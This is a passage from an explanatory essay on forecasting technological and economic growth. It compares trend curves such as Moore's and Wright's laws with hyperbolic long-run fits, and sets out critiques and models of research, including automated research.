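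For each set they estimated the equation

change in log(cost) = α + β × change in log(cumulative production)

The coefficient β gives the effect of experience. The constant α is the part of the change that happens regardless of how much the factory makes. In ordinary data, the growth of cumulative production hardly varies, so a regression can't separate the two terms and the estimates are very unstable. In the wartime data, experience and time were still correlated, at about 0.6 to 0.85, but the estimates were much more stable.

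| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, apart from the trend | Share of the total fall that comes from the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and the time trend mattered about equally to the wartime fall in prices, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps that conclusion. Neither Moore's law nor Wright's law alone would therefore have given a good forecast if someone had deliberately changed production. During the war, contract prices fell by about 0.8% a month while cumulative production grew by 3.5% a month. If orders had stopped, a forecaster using Moore's law would have expected prices to keep falling by 0.8% a month, and one using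 Wright's law would have expected no further fall. The regression implies a fall of about 0.4% a month.

The even split is only approximate. The labour data come mostly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and new machinery may have saved labour without saving as much money. The contract results rest on seven series, and the effect of experience disappears if the model gives each series its own time trend, although the margin of error still includes the original estimate. The split also depends on an estimate of how much of each product factories had made before the war. Other plausible estimates often gave the time trend a larger share, up to about 70%.

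The time trend stands for everything that lowered costs independently of a product's own output, such as ideas from other industries. The passing of time doesn't itself lower costs. The effect of experience could also partly reflect research and development, since the researchers had no monthly figures for research on each product. Separating these two groups of causes is enough to show that extra orders would have lowered costs, but not to show how they would have done so.

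### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described the general version of this problem in a paper on how governments evaluate economic policy. Their advisers predicted the effects of a new policy by putting it into large sets of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment, prices and employment. Lucas argued that this was a mistake, because the fitted numbers reflected how people had behaved under the old policy. People act on what they expect the government to do, so when policy changes, their behaviour changes, and so do the numbers.

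Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. For years, countries with higher inflation tended to have lower unemployment. This may have been a lasting trade-off, which would let a government create jobs by accepting higher inflation. Or it may have held only because inflation took people by surprise, so that firms saw their own prices rising, mistook this for stronger demand and hired more workers. In that case, the extra jobs would disappear once a government made high inflation permanent and firms came to expect it. While inflation is still a surprise, a lasting trade-off and a temporary one look the same in the data.

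Lucas thought the fitted equations could forecast quite well over short periods, but that this success was irrelevant to whether they could predict the effects of a new policy. A forecaster who extends Moore's law is in much the same position, because decades of good forecasts are evidence mainly about the next few years of human research.

The critique doesn't establish how large the change will be, or even whether progress will speed up or slow down. Predicting that requires a causal model, which also contains numbers fitted to past data. Yudkowsky's assumption that a doubling takes eighteen months of thinking comes from the same record of work by human researchers as Moore's law. He has to assume that the figure would stay the same for minds that think 64 times as fast, and no past data can confirm that either.

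## How accurate are forecasts made from the curve alone?

A forecaster who doesn't know what causes a trend can still find out how often similar trends have continued. One way is to run hindcasts, which extend a curve using only the data up to some past year and compare the result with the later values. After enough hindcasts, the forecaster knows roughly how large the errors tend to be at each time horizon and can attach error bars to a new forecast.

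Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer.

### A random walk with drift

Their version of Moore's law describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, from one year to the next:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, about −0.10 for a cost that falls by 10% a year. The term n(t) is that year's random shock, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of K.

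The more traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treats each departure from it as temporary. If expensive raw materials pushed last year's price above the line, the method forecasts an immediate drop back. A random walk model treats the shock as permanent, so its forecast starts from last year's actual price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

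To forecast h years ahead, they take the latest cost, work out the average yearly change over the past m years, and apply that change h times. The error is the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs, and its expected square is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h in the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated yearly drift, which repeats h times and is larger when the record is short. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K from the same record. It equals 2 when m is 5 and is close to 1 for a long record. For a forecast ten years ahead, the expected squared error is 60K² with five yearly changes and about 14K² with 33, so the typical error is about twice as large with the short record.

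Shocks also have some momentum, in that a bad year for costs tends to precede another bad year. Farmer and Lafond describe this with a number θ, which is zero if there is no momentum, and replace the last bracket with

[−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the 33 yearly changes up to then gave μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For 2023, ten years ahead:

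1. The central estimate is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or about $0.30.
2. The basic bracket is 10 + 100/33, or about 13.0. Multiplying by K² gives 0.293. (With 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond leave out the factor that is close to 1.)
3. Momentum of θ = 0.63 makes this about 1.8 times larger, or 0.529. Its square root, 0.73, is the standard deviation of the error.
4. Two standard deviations either way cover about 95% of outcomes. That is 1.46 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 4.3 in price.

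The 95% range for 2023 therefore runs from $0.07 to $1.29 in 2013 dollars. The table repeats the calculation for other horizons, and for a forecaster who had found the same drift and volatility in only ten yearly changes. (That forecaster's true ranges would be somewhat wider still, because ten years also give a poor estimate of K.)

| Years ahead | Central estimate | 95% range from 33 yearly changes | 95% range from 10 yearly changes |
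|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 | $0.54 to $1.02 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.17 to $1.45 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 | $0.05 to $1.80 |
| 20 | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.12 | $0.005 to $2.50 |

These ranges are wide but still informative. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, which matters to anyone deciding whether to build a coal plant.

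### Do the error bars hold up?

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the latest six years of data available at that point, for each later year up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, and their distribution had the predicted shape. Longer records also gave smaller errors, as expected if each technology's drift and volatility stay fairly constant.

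Part of this agreement comes from tuning. Without momentum, the predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones, whereas estimates of θ from each technology's own record averaged only about 0.25. So the error bars were tested against the same hindcasts that helped set their width. Still, adjusting one number didn't guarantee a good match at all twenty horizons.

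The choice of technologies is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1975 couldn't have known which technologies would fail that test. The hindcasts therefore show how reliably trends continue among technologies that did improve, and probably make trend forecasting look somewhat more accurate than it is for a new technology.

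Expert judgement, the usual alternative, also has a poor record. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 comparison of forecasts and actual outcomes for six energy technologies. Some forecasts came from experts and others from Moore's and Wright's laws, but all the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than actually occurred. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, the only bias was in the opposite direction, with progress slightly slower than predicted more than about eleven years ahead. The review also reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and that every count from 2014 to 2018 fell inside their prediction intervals. This is a modest success, since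 four years is a short test for a trend fitted to more than four decades of data.

### Choosing between rival curves

A forecaster also has to decide which curve to extend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts of six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Apart from Moore's law and Wright's law, they tried:

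- Wright's law with a delay of one year.
- Goddard's law, in which cost depends on how much the industry makes each year, through economies of scale.
- A combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws.
- Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

The forecast error here is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so a forecast three times too high counts the same as one three times too low. The square root of this error grew by about 0.025 for each year added to the forecast horizon.

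Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and Moore's law and the Wright–Goddard combination did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's combination fitted the past well but produced such large and erratic errors on the hidden data that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. It has an extra parameter, which tends to fit noise when the record is short. This is a problem for anyone who wants to add causes to a trend forecast, because a more realistic equation can easily forecast worse.

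Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison of Wright's and Moore's laws on their 51 products, using the random-walk approach. They divided each forecast error by the volatility of that product's cost, so that large errors for a volatile technology like computer memory wouldn't outweigh those for a steady one like milk. Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. In most cases the two laws' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

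The margin between Moore's law and Wright's law is narrow because production in these records grew so steadily. Lafond and colleagues show that with perfectly steady growth, even the expected errors of the two laws are identical. In their solar forecasts, the logarithm of the price falls by 0.1213 a year under Moore's law and by 0.1209 under Wright's. Wright's law could clearly outperform Moore's only if production growth fluctuated a lot, because researchers could then estimate how strongly cost responds to production.

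The hindcasts also gave Wright's law an advantage by using the true production figures. To predict a cost in 1990 from data up to 1980, the law requires the amount produced by 1990, which a real forecaster would have to predict too.

### Is the trend in information technology faster than exponential?

All of these tests cover a few decades at most, and a slowly rising growth rate is hard to see in that time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied much longer periods. They used six measures: how much data fits in a given volume, how fast cables carry it, how many instructions a machine executes per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century, starting with technologies such as mechanical calculators. The series include only machines that set a new record.

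Koh and Magee, who assembled the data, had fitted exponentials to them. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential. In terms of the equation ds/dt = k·s^p, they estimated p from the data instead of fixing it at 1. For all six measures, p was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times had been shrinking.

The margins of error on the dates at which these curves would reach infinity were too wide for the dates to mean much. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. They compared the fits using a score that penalises extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to show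 which type of curve fit best.

The growth rate of information technology rose over the long run, but it may have risen continuously or jumped once between two periods when it was constant. The candidate curves lie close together throughout the record and diverge widely beyond it. Nagy and colleagues fitted these curves to the whole record without testing them on hindcasts, and they warn that the curves may not predict anything. They also expect the curve made of two joined exponentials to forecast badly, since a trend that has broken once may break again.

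Farmer and Lafond take the result to mean that a plain exponential is reasonable for about fifty years or less, but an exponential can fail much sooner. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, just as one of the best-known trends in computing was ending.

### When clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps, or cycles, it runs per second. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), clock speeds rose about a hundredfold per decade until around 2004. The Council expected them only to about double per decade after that, and by 2010 processors were already ten times slower than the old trend implied. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling*, an Intel chip from 2004 and one from 2014 both ran at about 4 billion cycles per second, although the number of transistors had risen from about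 125 million to 1.4 billion.

The cause was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, typically about 1.4 per generation. Twice as many logic gates fit into the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The energy used by each switch falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Since 2 × 1.4 / 2.7 is about 1, a given area of chip produces about as much heat as before, so each generation could run faster without running hotter as long as this scaling held.

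Most of the energy saving comes from the lower voltage, because the energy used by each switch depends on the voltage squared. If the voltage stays the same, the energy falls only by a factor of 1.4, and a chip that uses all the extra speed produces twice as much heat per unit of area. By 2004 chip makers could hardly lower the voltage any further. As the computer scientist William Gropp explains in *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, Dennard's rule did not account for the minimum voltage that a transistor needs to switch on, or for the small current that it leaks even when off. Chips were also approaching 130 watts, about the most that air cooling can remove.

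Designers had made the problem worse by raising clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved. They split the work into smaller steps, with fewer gates in each. The National Research Council reports that a clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. That change made clocks roughly four times faster, but it couldn't continue for long because every step needs some gates. It also used a lot of power. After adjusting for manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as its i486 but consumed 23 times as much power.

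A list of clock speeds by year doesn't show that heat would end their growth. Power consumption was also growing exponentially, but it didn't affect clock speeds until the chips became too hot to cool, so the trend held until then. Fitting an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling, wouldn't have helped much. A standard S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, and at the pace of clock speeds it would reach half its ceiling less than five years later.

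A rough calculation suggests that even error bars reflecting the trend's volatility would have just missed the break in clock speeds. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had twenty years of data showing clock speeds growing a hundredfold per decade, with the volatility their fitted relationship predicts for so fast a trend. The formula then gives a 95% range for 2014 from about 2 times the 2004 speed to more than 4,000 times. Intel's speeds barely changed, so the outcome fell just below that range. If the actual series was less volatile than assumed, the forecaster's range would have been narrower and missed by more.

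People who studied the causes did not all do better, because a causal model can be as wrong as a fitted curve if it leaves out a cause that turns out to matter. Some engineers saw trouble coming, and the Council cites a paper from 2000 in which Agarwal, Keckler and Burger wrote of "the end of the road for conventional microarchitectures". But the semiconductor industry's own roadmap, which had detailed projections of transistor behaviour, predicted in 2006 that clocks would reach 20 billion cycles per second by 2012. According to the account that Gropp reproduces, the roadmap was right about the transistors but did not allow for the limit on power. The industry later cut the roadmap's expected growth from almost 18% a year to about 8%, and then to 4.3%.

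Whether Moore's law survived the stall depends on what one counts. Transistor counts kept rising, and chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks discusses a well-known chart of calculations per second per dollar that continues smoothly through this period. Its later points are chips with several processors, and the last two are graphics processors, which are very fast at some computations and poor at others. Brooks calls the change in what the chart measures "a bit of a sleight of hand", because a simple program doesn't run four times as fast on four processors. Someone who always switches to a measure that is still growing will find an unbroken trend, but nobody in 2004 could have used that trend to predict how fast an ordinary program would run in 2014.

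Farmer and Lafond's records include some broken trends, and the resulting forecast errors help set the width of the error bars, so the bars make some allowance for breaks of the size and frequency found in past technologies. Beyond that, the formula works only if the drift, volatility and momentum of the process behind the data stay the same. Machines didn't take over the research in any of the 53 technologies, so the error bars can't be used to estimate the probability of different effects that such a change might have on a trend.

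## Is the long historical record exponential at all?

The price records in Farmer and Lafond's tests cover a few decades each, which is too short to include a major change in how people produce things. The world economy has gone through at least two such changes, the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, so a curve fitted to thousands of years of data might be better evidence of whether another is coming. Several researchers have fitted such curves to much the same history, and their forecasts for this century range from modest growth to infinite output.

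The modest forecast comes from the most recent and best-measured part of the record. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts the average since 1820 at 1.7%. At 2%, income doubles every 35 years, and Americans in 2047 would be about 1.7 times as rich as in 2019. Roodman describes the conventional view that the world economy will grow by a total of 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will have less catching up to do.

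Even this stretch may not be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that, across countries and periods, productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Productivity here means how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital. The two patterns are hard to tell apart. If productivity starts out growing by 1% a year, after fifty years it reaches 1.64 times its starting level with exponential growth and 1.5 times with straight-line growth. Philippon (2023) found in *Additive Growth* that a single straight line doesn't fit longer periods either, because the yearly increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

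### The doomsday equation

The most famous long-run fit is about population. At the time, models of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that humans might be different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population could be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people. Using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, they arrived at

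N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth with p of about 2, and the estimates typically lay within about 7% of it. The fitted date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, which falls in the middle of November 2026. In Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke.

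The curve seemed to have a good record. By the paper's own calculation, Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve also did well for the first three decades after publication.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
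| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", but the growth rate had already peaked. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows that it reached 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. On the curve, growth would have reached 2.1% in 1980 and kept rising. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have missed the slowdown for about a quarter of a century, partly because the world had started out ahead of the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to falter only around 1993. When the date arrived, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates.

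People chose to have fewer children. The world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If this is right, technical progress first raised population growth and later lowered it. The hyperbola cannot describe this reversal, because its growth rate is a constant multiplied by a power of the population, so more people always mean faster growth, whatever numbers one puts in.

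A standard S-curve would have matched the slowdown better. But the usual reason for expecting an S-curve is that competition for limited resources slows growth, and this slowdown came mostly in countries that were getting richer. A forecaster using an S-curve could have predicted the shape correctly while being wrong about the cause.

Von Foerster and colleagues knew that people might intervene. They discussed a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to reduce the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he never expected the doomsday to happen. That seems right, and it makes the paper better as a warning than as a forecast. Its subtitle made the prediction conditional on the population continuing to grow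 as it had for two thousand years, and that condition failed within a decade.

A recent attempt to fix the curve has a similar weakness. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits the years from 1700 to 2000, but the real figures fall below it after that. Yakovenko then used a formula from quantum physics to replace the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The peak falls in 2030 because the formula always puts it on the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. By contrast, the United Nations' 2024 projection, which is based on births and deaths at each age, has the population growing until the 2080s.

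### Kremer's reason for the hyperbola

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a more careful justification in 1993. In its simplest form, the model has four steps:

1. Land is fixed, so with given technology, more people means less output per person.
2. Population grows until output per person falls to the level that just keeps it stable. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones.
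3. Each person has some chance of finding an idea that everybody can use, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people.
4. Population therefore also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is the case p = 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that the fit up to 1960 gave a p of about 2.2. For any hyperbola, the time left before it reaches infinity is 1 divided by (p − 1) times the current growth rate. With Kremer's p and the 2.1% growth rate of 1968, that is 39 years, so population would have become infinite in 2007. Kremer did not forecast this, because the full model allows population growth to fall once people become rich enough.

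Kremer also had evidence independent of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and from one another. By about 1500, the regions that had started with more people had more advanced technology and denser populations. The same amount of time had passed in every region, so the passage of time can't explain the differences. But there were only a handful of regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

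### Hanson's separate modes

Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, thinks that history contains a few long exponentials with jumps between them. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, looked at world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, over two million years. His preferred fit has three modes of growth:

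| Mode | Doubling time | When it becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, about 150 times slower than the hunting economy. Another jump of this size would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The abstract of another version of Hanson's paper uses the phrase "days, not years".

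He estimated the date by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. This gives 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on what one counts. The first two dates had already passed when he revised the paper, and all six are based on two or three earlier transitions.

Hanson's modes fit the record much better than a hyperbola, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%, but they also have more adjustable parameters, which makes a good fit easier. To test his models, he refitted them using only data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the next century. A simpler version, the sum of four exponentials, predicted a 35-fold increase, but his preferred version predicted only 22-fold.

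The preferred version's predictions have also been inaccurate since then. It implies that the world is in the middle of a slow transition to a 6.3-year doubling time, with growth of 5% to 6% a year around 2020. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year.

### Roodman's random shocks

Like von Foerster and Kremer, Roodman fitted a single accelerating curve, but allowed for luck. An epidemic might delay an invention by centuries, and because growth feeds on itself, the delay would affect everything that came later. Roodman's model of gross world product, y, is roughly

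growth rate of y = k·y^0.55 + δ + random shock

where δ is a steady gain or loss, such as the wearing out of equipment. The exponent comes from data for 10,000 BCE to 2019 and corresponds to p = 1.55. Roodman ran the model forward many times from 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty runs, output became infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

When Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Using different parts of the data moves the median to 2041 or 2060. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the model, the chance of avoiding it is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He doesn't take the result literally, since it conflicts with the laws of physics.

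The model also fails a test that Roodman ran. He fitted it to the data up to each date and checked at what percentile of the simulated outcomes the next observation fell. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. Growth rose more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and has recently been slower than it predicts.

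A smooth curve with p = 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, but actual world growth has been closer to 3%. The model's forecasts depend only on the latest level of output, so a slow decade postpones the date of infinite output but doesn't produce a forecast of another slow decade. Someone extending the 2% line, by contrast, carries the recent growth rate forward and ignores how it came about.

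The forecasts side by side:

| Fit | Data | Form | What follows if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | US income per person since the late 1800s | Exponential, 2% a year | 1.7 times the 2019 level in 2047 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population, 1–1958 | Hyperbola, p ≈ 2 | Infinite in 2026 |
| Kremer, simplest form | World population, one million BCE–1960 | Hyperbola, p ≈ 2.2 | Infinite around 2007, at the growth rate of 1968 |
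| Hanson | World product, two million BCE–2000 | Three exponentials | A jump to doubling within weeks, probably this century |
| Roodman | World product, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Hyperbola with shocks, p ≈ 1.55 | Infinite in 2047 (median) |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. For most of history, total output accelerated while income per person hardly changed, because growth mainly meant more people. But Hanson and Roodman both fitted total output and still disagree about whether growth speeds up continuously or in jumps.

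### How good are the ancient figures?

The choice between a hyperbola and a few jumps depends heavily on what happened before 1500, which nobody measured. Most long-run studies rely on a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries little more than guesses.

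In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the evidence for hyperbolic growth and found very little. Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long-standing hyperbolic trend.

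A modest error in the population estimate for 1 CE could account for the earlier acceleration. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.038% a year before 1 CE to 0.061% between 1 CE and 1500. If the true figure for 1 CE was 50% higher, growth instead fell from 0.042% to 0.034%. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 75% in either direction for that date.

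The output figures are even weaker, because researchers derived many of them from population. Brad De Long, whose series Hanson used, estimated ancient income from population growth, on the theory that the two moved together. Roodman rejected that method but filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose along with population. These figures therefore can't give much independent support to a model of how population and income interact.

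Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed with Garfinkel that the figures for 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use. But he argued that discarding them removes some of the evidence for continuous acceleration and also some of the main evidence against it, since growth in that period was slower than the hyperbola implies. He also argued that continuous acceleration is the simpler hypothesis, with fewer numbers to adjust, and that it fits the better data after 1500 much more closely than three exponentials do.

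Simplicity is a weak guide here because the reliable data contain only one great acceleration, which makes it hard to tell a general tendency to accelerate from a one-time event. Even if Garfinkel is right about jumps, growth could still accelerate sharply in the future. Hanson's modes are also jumps, and Roodman points out that if each one came faster than the last, the series would also end in a singularity.

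### Arguments that growth will slow

Other writers look at the same history and expect no explosion. Modis, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, argues that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Once a process reaches about 13% of its ceiling, an exponential fitted to its beginning is 15% too high, a gap people would notice. Modis also claims that a process below 10% of its ceiling can't have much effect on society. He concludes that anything that looks explosive today must be at 10% to 13% of its ceiling, and can grow only by a further factor of 7 to 10.

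The first step is sound for a standard S-curve, but the 10% rule is only an analogy, and history contradicts it. World output in 1820 was about 1% of its 2019 level, yet the industrial revolution was already changing how people lived. Likewise, transistor counts grew more than tenfold between 2004 and 2014, decades after computers had become important. Modis accepts that a new S-curve can start where an old one ends, but expects a period of slow growth in between. Such a period might explain the low growth since 1990, but we couldn't use it to predict how high the next curve will go.

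In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took more than 7,000 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873. He also found that American patents per person peaked in 1915. Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary, and the futurist John Smart argued that many newer innovations happen inside machines, where people who compile such lists don't notice them.

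Dividing by population also makes a large difference. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so innovations per year could have more than quadrupled without any rise in the rate per person. Huebner's result is evidence that there were fewer innovations per person, which is compatible with faster progress overall.

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that science advances in a straight line even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers grow exponentially. In his view, physics improved no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before, despite far greater resources. He reasoned that each discovery makes later research easier, but the best discoveries are made first and the rest get harder, so these effects roughly cancel out.

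Chollet illustrated this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set achievable with 100 units of effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries are worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet calls the decline exponential, but the first drop is 61% and the second only 21%, so these three figures don't fall by a constant percentage. More importantly, the field runs out of discoveries because Chollet gave it a fixed number. He acknowledges that with an unlimited supply, progress would be proportional to effort, and that he had no data.

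Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself, and concluded that it would stagnate unless its computing resources grew exponentially. This conclusion also assumes a limited supply, and it doesn't address what would happen if the AI's work paid for more computers. Philippon's evidence that productivity grows linearly gives Chollet some support, but productivity rose in larger steps after 1650, 1830 and 1930, which shows that even a linear trend can speed up.

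Records from after 1500 are good enough to rule out a single exponential for all of history, because they show that growth became many times faster. They can't show whether the steady growth of the past 120 years is permanent or a pause. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked, considers 120 years too short to rule out another rise in the growth rate.

Economists don't have a settled explanation for the steadiness either. Roodman shows that standard growth models in which population, capital and technology all depend on output for their growth almost never produce steady growth unless the modeller adds something that grows at a fixed rate. Population is the usual candidate, but in the United States its growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace.

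In Kremer's model, growth accelerated because extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This link between output and ideas broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another great acceleration. Machines that could do research would restore the link, since a richer economy could build more of them.

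## What does a model of research predict that the curve does not?

Machine researchers would speed up growth only if ideas didn't become harder to find faster than machines could look for them. Kremer's simplest model leaves this difficulty out, because its growth rate depends only on the number of people. The economist Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that puts the difficulty in, and it has become the usual starting point for work on automated research:

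dA/dt = θ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of the technology, for example the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is research labour, the number of people working on the technology.
- θ is a constant that sets the timescale.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is ½, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
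- β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth forever. If it is above 0, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain each year, because they have already found the easier ideas.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ·L^λ/A^β. For this to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of technology. Steady growth is therefore

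growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

In this model, a technology improves exponentially only while research effort grows exponentially too. The technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort.

### The researchers behind Moore's law

Chip density is the best-known test of the equation. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As their working paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains, they added up the research spending of about forty chip makers and equipment suppliers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

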